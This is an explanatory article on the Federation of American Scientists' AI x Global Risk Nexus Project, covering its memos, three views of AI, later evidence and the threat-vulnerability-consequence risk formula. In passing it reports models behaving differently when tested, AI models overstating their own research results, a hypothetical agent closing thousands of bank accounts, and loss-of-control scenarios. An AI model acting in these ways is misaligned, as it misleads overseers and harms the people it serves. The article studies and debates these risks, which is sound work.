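# The AI x Global Risk Nexus Project of the Federation of American Scientists

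## The project, its sponsors and its publications

The AI x Global Risk Nexus Project was a study of how building artificial intelligence into the nuclear, biological, cyber and military fields changes the dangers in them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank in Washington, ran it between September 2024 and May 2026 with money from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. "Global risk" here means the possibility of harm large enough to kill very many people, destabilise states or threaten human survival. FAS held workshops for invited experts, published six memos, and drew the work together in a final report, *Converging Risks* (2026).

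On 11 September 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) announced a $1.5 million grant in a press release, *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). The grant was for 18 months of work on nuclear deterrence, bioengineering, "autonomy and lethality" and cyber security. The plan included workshops, fellowships, directed research and a global summit in Washington in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which made the grant, gives the same sum and purpose in its own record, *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)* (2025). The first workshop took place in February 2025. FAS put up a web page for the project, *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025), on 14 July 2025 and has since added each publication to it.

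| Memo | Published | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders | June 2025 | 27 February 2025, 30 people |
| Military integration | December 2025 | 2025 |
| Biological risks | January 2026 | 12 June 2025, more than 50 people |
| Cyber risks | January 2026 | 17 July 2025, about 50 people |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI that matches skilled people at most mental work of economic value | January 2026 | 18 September 2025, about 80 people |
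| Nuclear risks | March 2026 | 10 February 2026, more than 60 people |

*Converging Risks* came out in May 2026 with a short booklet for policymakers, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). FAS held the promised summit as a forum on Capitol Hill and a gala, which it advertised together on a page titled *AI & Global Risk Gala*. The gala, on 20 May 2026 at the International Spy Museum, marked the end of the project, according to a press release from the Federation of American Scientists (2026). FAS gave awards there to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the campaigner Sneha Revanur, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and the senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal.

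Three months later, on 21 August, FAS's *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) looked back on the work. Its main lesson was that AI "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist" rather than only adding a new one.

### The two organisations and the people

Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded FAS in November 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, and it took its present name the next year. The founders believed that people with technical training have a duty to see that their work benefits humankind. Nuclear weapons have remained central to the federation's work, alongside biological and chemical weapons and government secrecy.

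FLI, founded in 2014, is much younger. It is best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. FLI still campaigns on the issue, and its January 2026 newsletter was headed *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken*.

Jon Wolfsthal, the director of FAS's Global Risk Program, led the project at first. He had left that post by March 2026, and Yong-Bee Lim, the program's associate director, led the project through to its final report. Lim has since left FAS, according to a National Academy of Medicine (2026) agenda for a meeting in August. Oliver Stephenson, who was associate director for AI and emerging technology policy at FAS, wrote at least six of the papers that workshop participants read in advance. Andrew Reddie, the founder of the Berkeley Risk and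 Security Lab, joined as senior adviser.

### From workshop to memo, and from memos to report

An appendix to *Converging Risks* explains why FAS chose workshops. Nuclear specialists were discussing command systems, biologists were discussing weapons design, and AI researchers were arguing about the pace of progress, while officials had to deal with all of it at once without a common language. FAS wanted to bring these people together but did not ask them to agree.

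For the cyber workshop, for example, FAS and FLI brought about fifty people from universities, companies and government to the National Press Club in Washington. The participants had three papers to read beforehand. One explained to the AI researchers how security professionals divide an attack into stages, from scouting a target to stealing its data, and to the security professionals how more data, more computing power and better algorithms had made AI models more capable. Panels then discussed the subject. FAS wrote up the day in *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), which has a part called "What we heard" and a list of policy options that no participant had to endorse. It also includes the three papers, so readers can compare them with what FAS reports that the participants concluded.

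Much of the final report's content came from complaints that recurred across the workshops. Participants in the cyber workshop said that government bodies lacked what FAS calls translation capacity, the ability to understand what new AI systems can do and to act on it. Seven months later, participants in the nuclear workshop made much the same complaint. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records their view that policymakers did not know the models well enough to write precise rules and that AI developers did not know how nuclear forces operate. *Converging Risks* treats "translation infrastructure" as part of the foundation for all its recommendations. It adds its own framework for such themes, which treats risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence and divides opinion about AI into three views.

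The project's publications contain a few errors. The appendix gives a total of six roundtables, but its list includes one on "cross-domain" risk that has no memo of its own, and only one on nuclear matters, although FAS held two and published a memo on each. The AGI memo, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), opens with a description of the biology workshop, evidently copied by mistake. These errors don't affect the substance, but anyone citing the AGI memo will need to take the meeting's date and subject from its summary rather than its first page.

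Workshops like these are good at revealing what informed people worry about, as well as seldom-published facts about institutions. At the first one, according to FAS's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), participants who had worked in government pointed out that much military computing runs on very old systems, which limits how fast anyone could add AI to them.

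The method cannot show how likely any outcome is. The memos report that "participants broadly agreed" or that "several experts" warned of something, but they give no counts or probabilities, and the organisers chose whom to invite. The AGI forum also met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so an outsider cannot weigh a warning by the track record of the person who gave it. Participants' views on when AGI would arrive ranged from within this decade to ten or twenty years away, and some thought the idea too incoherent to merit policymakers' attention. FAS fairly describes its account of the forum as "a curated interpretation".

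A theme's recurrence at several workshops is also weaker evidence for it than it might seem, because the same few people prepared the workshops. In a paper for the cyber workshop, Stephenson divided the dangers of AI into two kinds: it can lower barriers, so that more people can do harm, or push the frontier, so that new kinds of harm become possible. The first finding of the biology memo, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), is that AI is "lowering barriers and raising the ceiling". Stephenson had also written one of the papers for that workshop. The biologists may have arrived at the scheme independently, since it is common in the field, but there is no way to tell from the memos.

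FAS published the biology memo seven months after its workshop and the cyber memo six months after, so the memos are best read as records of opinion on the day of each meeting. A bracketed note in the cyber memo says that AI agents had become markedly more reliable since the discussion. The biology participants complained of a similar lag in research, saying that the studies shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and had used AI models from 2022.

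### How independent is the work?

Besides providing funding, FLI convened the workshops with FAS, and Hamza Chaudhry, who leads FLI's work on AI and national security, wrote two of the preparatory papers. His paper for the biology workshop dealt with how to conceive of the risks. His paper for the cyber workshop dealt with protecting model weights, the learned numbers that encode what an AI model can do. The security of weights then became one of the five findings in the cyber memo and one of its eight policy options. An employee of the sponsor therefore helped set the terms in which the participants discussed the subject. This does not prove that his paper led to the memo's conclusions, since many security specialists with no tie to FLI also worry about the theft of weights.

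The forum on AGI raises a similar doubt. The grant announcement did not name AGI among its subjects, though its list was open-ended. AI that escapes human control is a central concern of FLI. One paper for the forum listed several grand strategies for AI, including *Keep the Future Human*, in which Anthony Aguirre argues for building AI tools instead of AGI. The list names Aguirre but does not identify him as the head of FLI.

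Other evidence suggests that the funders did not dictate the conclusions. The memos and the final report state that their views are the authors' and not necessarily the funders'. Such disclaimers are easy to make, and the contents are better evidence. The headline recommendations of *Converging Risks* do not include a pause in AI development, the demand that made FLI famous. The cyber memo reports that attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative", a finding that a campaigner would be unlikely to request. *Converging Risks* also gives a full and fair account of sceptics who regard today's AI as overhyped and talk of superintelligence as a way to keep investment flowing, a view that would make much of FLI's work a distraction. Reddie, the senior adviser, co-wrote one of the papers that the report cites for this position.

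After describing the sceptics, however, the authors mostly examine global risk through the other two views. No workshop took as its subject the sceptics' own worries, which include fraud, the exploitation of workers and governments buying systems that do not work. So if the sponsor did influence the project, the influence is more likely to show in the choice of questions than in the answers. When a memo cites a document for a fact, the fact is as reliable as that document, whoever paid for the memo. Readers have more reason for caution when a memo presents a subject as urgent because participants kept returning to it, since the organisers chose both the subject and the participants.

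### Basic terms

Six terms recur throughout the project's publications. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. GPT-4, for example, was a frontier system in 2023 but is not one now. A capability is dual-use if it can help or harm, depending on who uses it and under what safeguards. For example, both defenders and attackers can use software that finds security holes.

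A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, rules, incentives and routines that shape its use. If a bank uses a program to rank security alerts, the system also includes the analyst who reads the alerts, the number she must clear in a shift, and the manager who decides what happens when she misses one. *Converging Risks* treats the whole system, not just the model, as the right thing to study in most important cases, because the same program can be safe in one office and dangerous in another.

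The capability–reliability gap is the difference between being able to do a task once and doing it consistently enough for others to rely on it. A model may solve a hard programming problem and then fail on a very similar one. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish a ten-step task without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent. Participants at the cyber workshop discussed research in which AI agents could manage software tasks of about an hour with 50 per cent reliability, which is impressive but would be unacceptable in a missile-warning system.

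TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, the checks on what a system can do and whether it fits its purpose. Testing means observing how the system behaves under set conditions, and evaluation means judging the results against stated criteria. Verification means checking whether the builders met the design requirements, and validation means checking whether the design suits the real job. The bank's alert program could pass verification by ranking the specified thousand alerts a minute, but fail validation because the analysts cannot understand its rankings.

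Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. A model that does well on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, has not shown that it can practise law. A high score on virology questions does not establish that a model could help someone carry out harmful laboratory work. Low scores can also mislead, since a model that fails a written test may manage the task once connected to the right tools. *Converging Risks* adds a newer difficulty, "evaluation awareness", in which some models behave differently when tested than in ordinary use, so even a well-designed test may give the wrong result.

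## Three views of what kind of technology AI is

In the first chapter of *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists divides opinion about AI into three camps, which it calls mirage, normal technology and autonomous power. Many people borrow from more than one. The camps disagree about how capable AI will become and about who is acting when AI does something: the people who sell and buy it, the organisations that rebuild their work around it, or the AI system itself. Officials take sides even if they have never heard of the dispute, since one who spends a budget on prosecuting false claims about AI products has a different technology in mind from one who spends it on guarding data centres.

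### The mirage view

Sceptics in the mirage camp hold that today's systems have deep and lasting limits. They think AI looks general only because companies pick flattering tests and demonstrations and people readily imagine a mind behind fluent text. They doubt that AI companies will ever turn a profit. They see the only actors as people, namely the investors, vendors, commentators and officials who credit a limited tool with extraordinary powers. FAS calls AI in this view a "charismatic technology", a term it takes from the researcher Morgan Ames.

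The sceptics compare AI with cryptocurrencies, which attracted speculative money and claims that they would transform civilisation but have had few valuable uses. They also point to AI's past, when researchers more than once promised too much and funders then lost patience.

Limited technology can still do harm. A bubble diverts capital and creates pressure to deploy systems before they are ready. Officials preoccupied with superintelligence may neglect everyday harms such as fraud and biased decisions. The sceptics recommend careful procurement and prefer specific tools with a record of working.

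All three camps accept that current systems fail in unexpected places, but the sceptical view also depends on the claim that better training will not remove these failures. Earlier disappointments with AI support that claim only if the present boom resembles the earlier ones.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They later wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title but would not have made the contrast with superintelligence clear.

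They base their case on the difference between three processes. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products. People and organisations then adopt the products, which often means changing how they work. Methods can improve greatly in months, but they affect the economy only after the two slower steps. Their main example is electricity, which hardly raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners benefited only when they rebuilt their plants around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

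Adoption is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognised. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a car cannot safely learn from millions of crashes. Many people can also use AI without using it much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for no more than 3.5 per cent of working hours.

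They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. But they deny that capable systems must therefore gain power, since the organisations that deploy them can withhold it. A firm can audit a system, monitor it, install automatic shutoffs and limit its access to what its task requires. A program that took orders absurdly literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with a major one.

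They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI works against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no such measurement could settle it.

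The dangers FAS lists under this view are brittle systems, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), uneven adoption between countries, and new abilities for unskilled attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to inequality, surveillance and concentrated power. They favour resilience, preparing society to absorb shocks and recover from them. They reject what they call nonproliferation, trying to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on openly released models. A single leak could defeat such a policy, and a flaw in one of the few permitted models would affect all its users.

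The essay leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. This is awkward for FAS, which applies the normal technology view to armed forces and nuclear weapons, although the view's best-known defenders have not argued that it holds there.

### AI as an autonomous power

In this view, AI systems may become actors in their own right. Its supporters think that AI may come to far exceed human abilities, that the effects could arrive within years, and that even well-meaning developers may be unable to control the result. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this could happen in a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, which trains AI to speed up AI research.

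The story centers on a "progress multiplier." A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company with AI assistance improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without it. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, and by the end of 2027 its systems surpass people at every task.

The multiplier also makes research reach any natural limit sooner. Suppose that under human researchers the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year, and that ideas for further savings run out after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but the ideas would run out in 18 to 37 days. The authors therefore expect a short, very steep rise that levels off, rather than endless acceleration.

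This camp finds comparisons with steam and electricity inadequate because those technologies could not design better versions of themselves. Its members instead compare AI to evolution, unfamiliar forms of intelligence and pandemics, which can spread faster than institutions can contain them. These comparisons make the danger easier to picture but do not show how likely it is. In this view, the main risks are a permanent loss of control and the concentration of power in whoever controls the strongest systems. The corresponding policies are control over frontier AI, oversight of computing power and tight security for data centres.

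The scenario's title has misled some readers. In a November 2025 note, the authors explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year when the probabilities peak early and then decline over many years. Lifland, one of the authors, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. If 2027 passes without AGI, that will count against the view but won't refute it.

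The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has also answered Narayanan and Kapoor directly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper argues that the boldest adopters set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. Hospitals may still lack a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in a survey it cites, 76 per cent of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. The adopters who matter most in the scenario are governments, armed forces and the AI companies themselves. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than in the scenario.

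The disagreement depends mainly on what happens inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because risks come mainly from deployment. But a company that uses its models to design their successors has already deployed them, without waiting for a regulator or a customer, so the long delay before electricity brought large benefits is a poor guide. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's share of such research to grow gradually. Their critics accept this but reply that exponential growth is gradual too. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that a technology's effects may arrive slowly at first even if it is unlike earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor can still answer that a brilliant system inside a laboratory needs access and authority before it can do much outside. How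 easily it could get them depends on security and institutions, so comparisons with electricity cannot settle the question.

### Six disagreements and a dilemma

FAS traces the dispute to six disagreements about agency, the unit of analysis, reference classes, evidence, pace and the meaning of safety. The differences between them are easier to see in a hypothetical case where a bank tells an AI agent to cut costs and the agent closes thousands of customers' accounts overnight.

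A sceptic would blame the vendor who oversold the agent and the executive who bought it. Someone from the normal technology camp would ask how the bank came to let the agent act without review, while a believer in autonomous power would also ask what the agent was pursuing. This disagreement over agency leads investigators to study different things. One tests the model, another reads the bank's procedures, and a third looks at competition between banks. All three might be right even if they seem to contradict one another.

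They would also compare the accident to different precedents, such as a failed software project, the early electric factory or the arrival of a new species. FAS thinks many policy disputes come down to this choice of reference class. For evidence, some would extrapolate from test scores, others would collect records of failures in use, and others would rely on thought experiments because they fear that direct evidence of the worst risks would come too late. They would disagree about whether a far better agent would arrive within months and whether other banks would need years to adopt it. They would also understand "safety" differently. An engineer would add a cut-out in case of accident, a security specialist would check whether an intruder had hijacked the agent, and an alignment researcher would examine the agent's goals.

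Evidence can narrow the dispute over pace fairly soon, but it can do much less to settle what AI should be compared to, because any new fact has to be interpreted through one comparison or another.

Governments cannot wait for agreement, and FAS describes their position with a term from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the "evidence dilemma." AI's abilities change quickly, but researchers need time to learn how those changes affect society. A government that acts early may lock in rules aimed at the wrong danger, while one that waits may face irreversible harm, because nobody can recall an ability once it has spread. AI's unevenness also makes the evidence harder to interpret, since a jump in test scores may mean little in practice and an embarrassing failure may reveal little about the trend.

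Acting early, like waiting, can do harm that is hard to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that licensing would permanently enlarge the state's power over what people may build and publish. All three camps could support measures that avoid this dilemma, such as better testing, officials who understand the systems, and more openness from developers. Openly releasing model weights is a much harder case, because it would spread power and help defenders if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligence impossible to contain.

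### What later evidence supports

The strongest evidence against the mirage view came from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. A version written for the program Lean lets a computer check every step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found that the proof contained a completely new construction. Later that month OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*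 (November 2026).

These results are hard to attribute to gamed benchmarks, since nobody had an answer key. They undermine the premise that AI's limits will persist, and they support the autonomous power camp's premise that AI is gaining new kinds of ability. They also fit poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would far outperform people in relatively few real-world intellectual tasks. But they don't undermine the pair's view of adoption, because mathematics lacks the obstacles that slow AI's adoption in hospitals. As in chess, a computer can easily check the work, and a mistake hurts nobody. A proof also doesn't show whether the AI that wrote it would be hard to control.

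*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that measures AI's abilities, examined the pace of progress using OpenAI's own figures for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of the company's code. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural ones, the number of equally likely options a model was in effect choosing between shrank by 2 per cent a year before the change and by 14 per cent a year after it.

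That supports the premise of rapid progress, but it doesn't show that AI caused the speed-up, which the autonomous power view needs for its feedback loop. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power all at once.

Broader measures of ability leave the same doubt. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer argues that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so in late 2025. On this account, Anthropic may have sped up because it made the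 same change in training method later, and the speed-up can be explained without AI systems doing research.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is an artefact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small sample of text. The speed-up is probably real, since other measures have also risen faster, but its cause is still unclear.

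A more direct test of AI-run research produced evidence against the autonomous power camp's shorter timetables. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked frontier models to invent a training technique as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, the best model achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

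The test covers a single invention, and *AI 2027* does not require AI to invent methods on its own at this stage. A multiplier of 1.5 could come from AI that only writes code and runs experiments faster for human researchers. But the steeper part of the curve also requires AI to choose good ideas, and on that point the result is evidence against the view, at least for the models of mid-2026.

Adoption is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and use at work is rising gradually. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had not grown. The lack of growth in that share gives some support to sceptics, while the gradual rise in use fits the normal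 technology view. Neither figure counts much against the autonomous power view, whose supporters care about a few laboratories and governments rather than the average firm.

One experiment helps to explain why AI's profits lag behind its abilities. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models everyday work from their own research institute, such as graphic design and project planning, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The best models scored 65 per cent on average. That is far too high for AI's abilities to be a mirage, but an employer would still need people to find and fix the models' mistakes.

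### The decision to set the sceptics aside

In the summary of *Converging Risks*, FAS says it relies mainly on the normal technology and autonomous power views because the report's central questions are "most visible" from those views. It keeps the mirage view as a caution against hype about particular products.

The obvious objection is that this is circular, because researchers who choose viewpoints by how much danger each one reveals will find plenty of it. FAS can reply that it was asking what could go wrong if AI proves capable, and that it never put a probability on the result. That is a legitimate kind of study. Engineers study how a building would burn without predicting a fire. But policymakers have limited money, and they will read a long account of possible disasters as a claim about priorities.

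The choice has another drawback, because hype can itself create a global risk. A general who believes a vendor's claims and puts a poor system into missile warning may cause a catastrophe even though the AI is not capable. FAS covers such failures under the normal technology view, as brittle systems and misplaced trust. It pays less attention to why anyone would buy such a system, a question sceptics have thought hardest about. One reason is a boom that rewards exaggeration.

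Events since May show that FAS was right to drop the mirage camp's prediction that AI will stay limited, but should have kept more of the camp's habit of checking claims against results. After the autumn's proofs, it would be reckless to plan on AI staying that limited. But the proofs are evidence of ability, not of harm, and the flat profit figure and the models' inflated accounts of their own research both show why such checks are needed.

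### Five questions for a licence to train large models

FAS suggests asking five questions of any policy proposal to expose its hidden assumptions. For example, a simple proposal might have Congress require a licence for any training run that uses more than 10^26 calculations, five times the figure *AI 2027* gives for GPT-4. An agency could refuse the licence until the developer passed safety and security tests.

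*Who or what does the proposal treat as the actor: people, people working with AI, or AI systems?* The law binds developers, but it targets the model, since it applies before anyone has used it. That makes sense if a dangerous system could act while still inside the company that trained it. If AI is normal technology, the law misses the hospital that installs a model carelessly and the criminal who misuses one.

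Supporters of licences often think of AI as similar to nuclear material. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply that nuclear controls worked, at enormous cost, because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent. They prefer to compare AI to encryption. The US government once restricted the export of encryption and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. It later backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

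Supporters can point out that frontier models need advanced chips in huge data centres, which are physical and hard to hide, but developers need fewer chips each year for the same result. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given ability 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about a forty-fourth of the computing power needed in 2019. Their runs were at least ten million times smaller than the licence threshold, so the figure may not hold at that scale, but models below any fixed threshold will become steadily more capable.

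*What kind of risk or opportunity is it about?* The licence addresses rare and extreme harm from the largest models. It doesn't address fraud or careless use, and it could increase another risk by leaving the field to a few rich companies. Kapoor and Narayanan think a measure needs stronger justification the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A licence passed by Congress would avoid only the last of these problems.

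*What evidence would support or challenge the existence of the risk?* The case for the licence would be stronger if AI systems began to do most of the research behind their successors, or if dangerous abilities appeared only in models above the threshold. It would be weaker if smaller or openly released models soon had the same abilities. Kapoor and Narayanan expect these models to catch up within a few months at most, which is long enough to repair some weaknesses but too short for the licence to be a lasting barrier. They propose building resilience instead, but admit that American governments have done little of this, so a licence may look better when compared with the resilience that exists now than with what they propose.

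Evidence that AI progress has sped up may not reach the public in time. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, and the public learned of it in November because the company chose to publish. If algorithms had been improving at three times the ordinary rate, those nine months would have brought more than two years' worth of ordinary progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is also becoming harder. Congress could shorten the delay by requiring large developers to report their loss figures and the share of their research that AI carries out.

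A limit could also use loss instead of computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits of this kind and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve. A limit on loss would catch gains from better data and methods that a limit on computing power misses. But Kaplan points out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and use their knowledge. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. A limit on loss would therefore give companies good reason to put their effort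 into reinforcement learning.

The licence as drafted is therefore weak even for someone who accepts the autonomous power view, because its threshold becomes less meaningful every year. A duty to report would be useful to all three camps. Sceptics could check the companies' claims, and the other two would get earlier warning of a change in pace. Whether to add a power to halt training depends mostly on timing, because people who expect the decisive evidence to arrive too late will want that power in law before they can prove it is needed.

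## Risk as threat, vulnerability and consequence

Officials have to decide where to spend next year's money even if they are unsure what AI will become. To help them think about that choice, the second chapter of *Converging Risks* offers the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence (TVC). The Federation of American Scientists then devotes a chapter to each term.

Threat means the actors, intentions and capabilities that could lead to harm. Vulnerability is a weakness in a system or institution that lets a threat take effect, and consequence is the harm that follows. If a criminal gang locks a hospital's computers and demands a ransom, the threat is the gang and its tools, the vulnerability is a flaw in the hospital's network, and the consequence includes canceled operations.

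To calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, analysts assign a number to each. Brown and Cox (2011) describe the usual method, which they go on to criticize, in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) measures vulnerability in the same way when the danger is deliberate, according to its definition in the IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)*.

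### From floods to terrorism

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which Congress requested, traces this method to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. For a river, the threat is the chance in any year that the flow exceeds a given level. The vulnerability is the chance that the water then gets over or through the levees, and the consequence is the damage on the flood plain. Engineers have decades of records and can compare their estimates with real floods.

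After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials wanted a similar measure for terrorism. In its 2002 strategy, the White House planned to measure risk by matching threats with vulnerabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk Assessment in the President's National Strategy for Homeland Security*. DHS needed such a measure to divide its grants. At first it more or less equated risk with population, as the National Research Council recounts. Later it added up scores for threat, the vulnerability of infrastructure and population density, and finally it switched from adding to multiplying. FAS notes that US intelligence agencies also typically use the formula in their risk assessments.

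In 2006 Michael Chertoff, then the secretary of homeland security, explained the purpose of the formula in a remark that opens the chapter *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, by Ezell, Bennett and colleagues. He said officials should rank risks by looking at all three terms and then apply their resources "in a cost-effective manner". Multiplication suits this purpose because halving any one factor halves the risk, so officials can look for the factor that is cheapest to lower, even if another one is more frightening.

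FAS illustrates this with polio. The virus once spread widely among people with no immunity, and it could paralyse or kill them. Health workers lowered vulnerability by vaccinating people, without having to destroy the virus or learn to cure paralysis. Vaccination also reduced the threat because the virus had fewer hosts to spread from.

Its other case is nuclear arms control in the Cold War. Neither superpower could get rid of the other's hostility, but hotlines and early-warning agreements made it less likely that a leader would misread the other side and escalate by mistake. FAS counts that as a reduction in vulnerability. Treaties that limited the number of weapons aimed to reduce the consequences of a war, though the one FAS names, New START, dates from 2010, after the Cold War. FAS acknowledges in a footnote that how much these measures achieved is open to dispute. In both cases, the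 formula classifies measures that people had already found without it.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose terrorists try to attack a country's power grid once every five years on average, or 0.2 times a year. One attempt in ten succeeds, and each successful attack costs $5 billion. The risk is 0.2 × 0.1 × $5 billion, or $100 million a year. In most years the country would lose nothing, and about once in fifty years it would lose $5 billion.

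The grid's operator has two options, each costing $20 million a year. Better security would halve an attacker's chance of success and save $50 million a year. Spare transformers would cut the cost of a successful attack by a fifth and save $20 million a year. Security is the better buy, since the transformers only break even. If the operator has already paid for security, half as many attacks succeed, so the transformers would save only $10 million a year, half of what they cost.

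FAS says AI may affect all three factors at once. It may give attackers better tools, make systems so complex that people miss their weaknesses, and speed up events so that people have less time to limit the damage. If AI raised each factor in the example by half, there would be 0.3 attempts a year, each with a 0.15 chance of succeeding and costing $7.5 billion. The risk would be $337.5 million a year, about 3.4 times as high as before.

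Increasing only one factor by half would add $50 million, so someone who studied the three factors separately and added up the results would expect a total of $250 million. The other $87.5 million is a good reason to study the factors together, because it comes from their combination: there are more attempts, more of them succeed, and each success costs more.

The 3.4-fold figure does not show that AI has raised the risk by that much, or at all, since defenders use AI too. If AI raised threat and consequence by half each but helped defenders halve vulnerability, the risk would rise by only an eighth. If defenders also kept consequence from rising, the risk would fall by a quarter. Even a real 3.4-fold rise might be hard to detect. The National Research Council reports that uncertainty by a factor of three to ten is common in mature risk assessments, including those for natural hazards with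 long records.

An average also hides the difference between a steady loss and a rare disaster. A rich country can absorb a loss of $5 billion every fifty years but not its own destruction, even if that is so improbable that the average yearly loss looks small. The National Research Council doubts that even utility theory, economists' standard way to weigh uncertain outcomes, works well when the probability is extremely small and the harm extremely large. Many of the dangers FAS calls global risks are of this kind.

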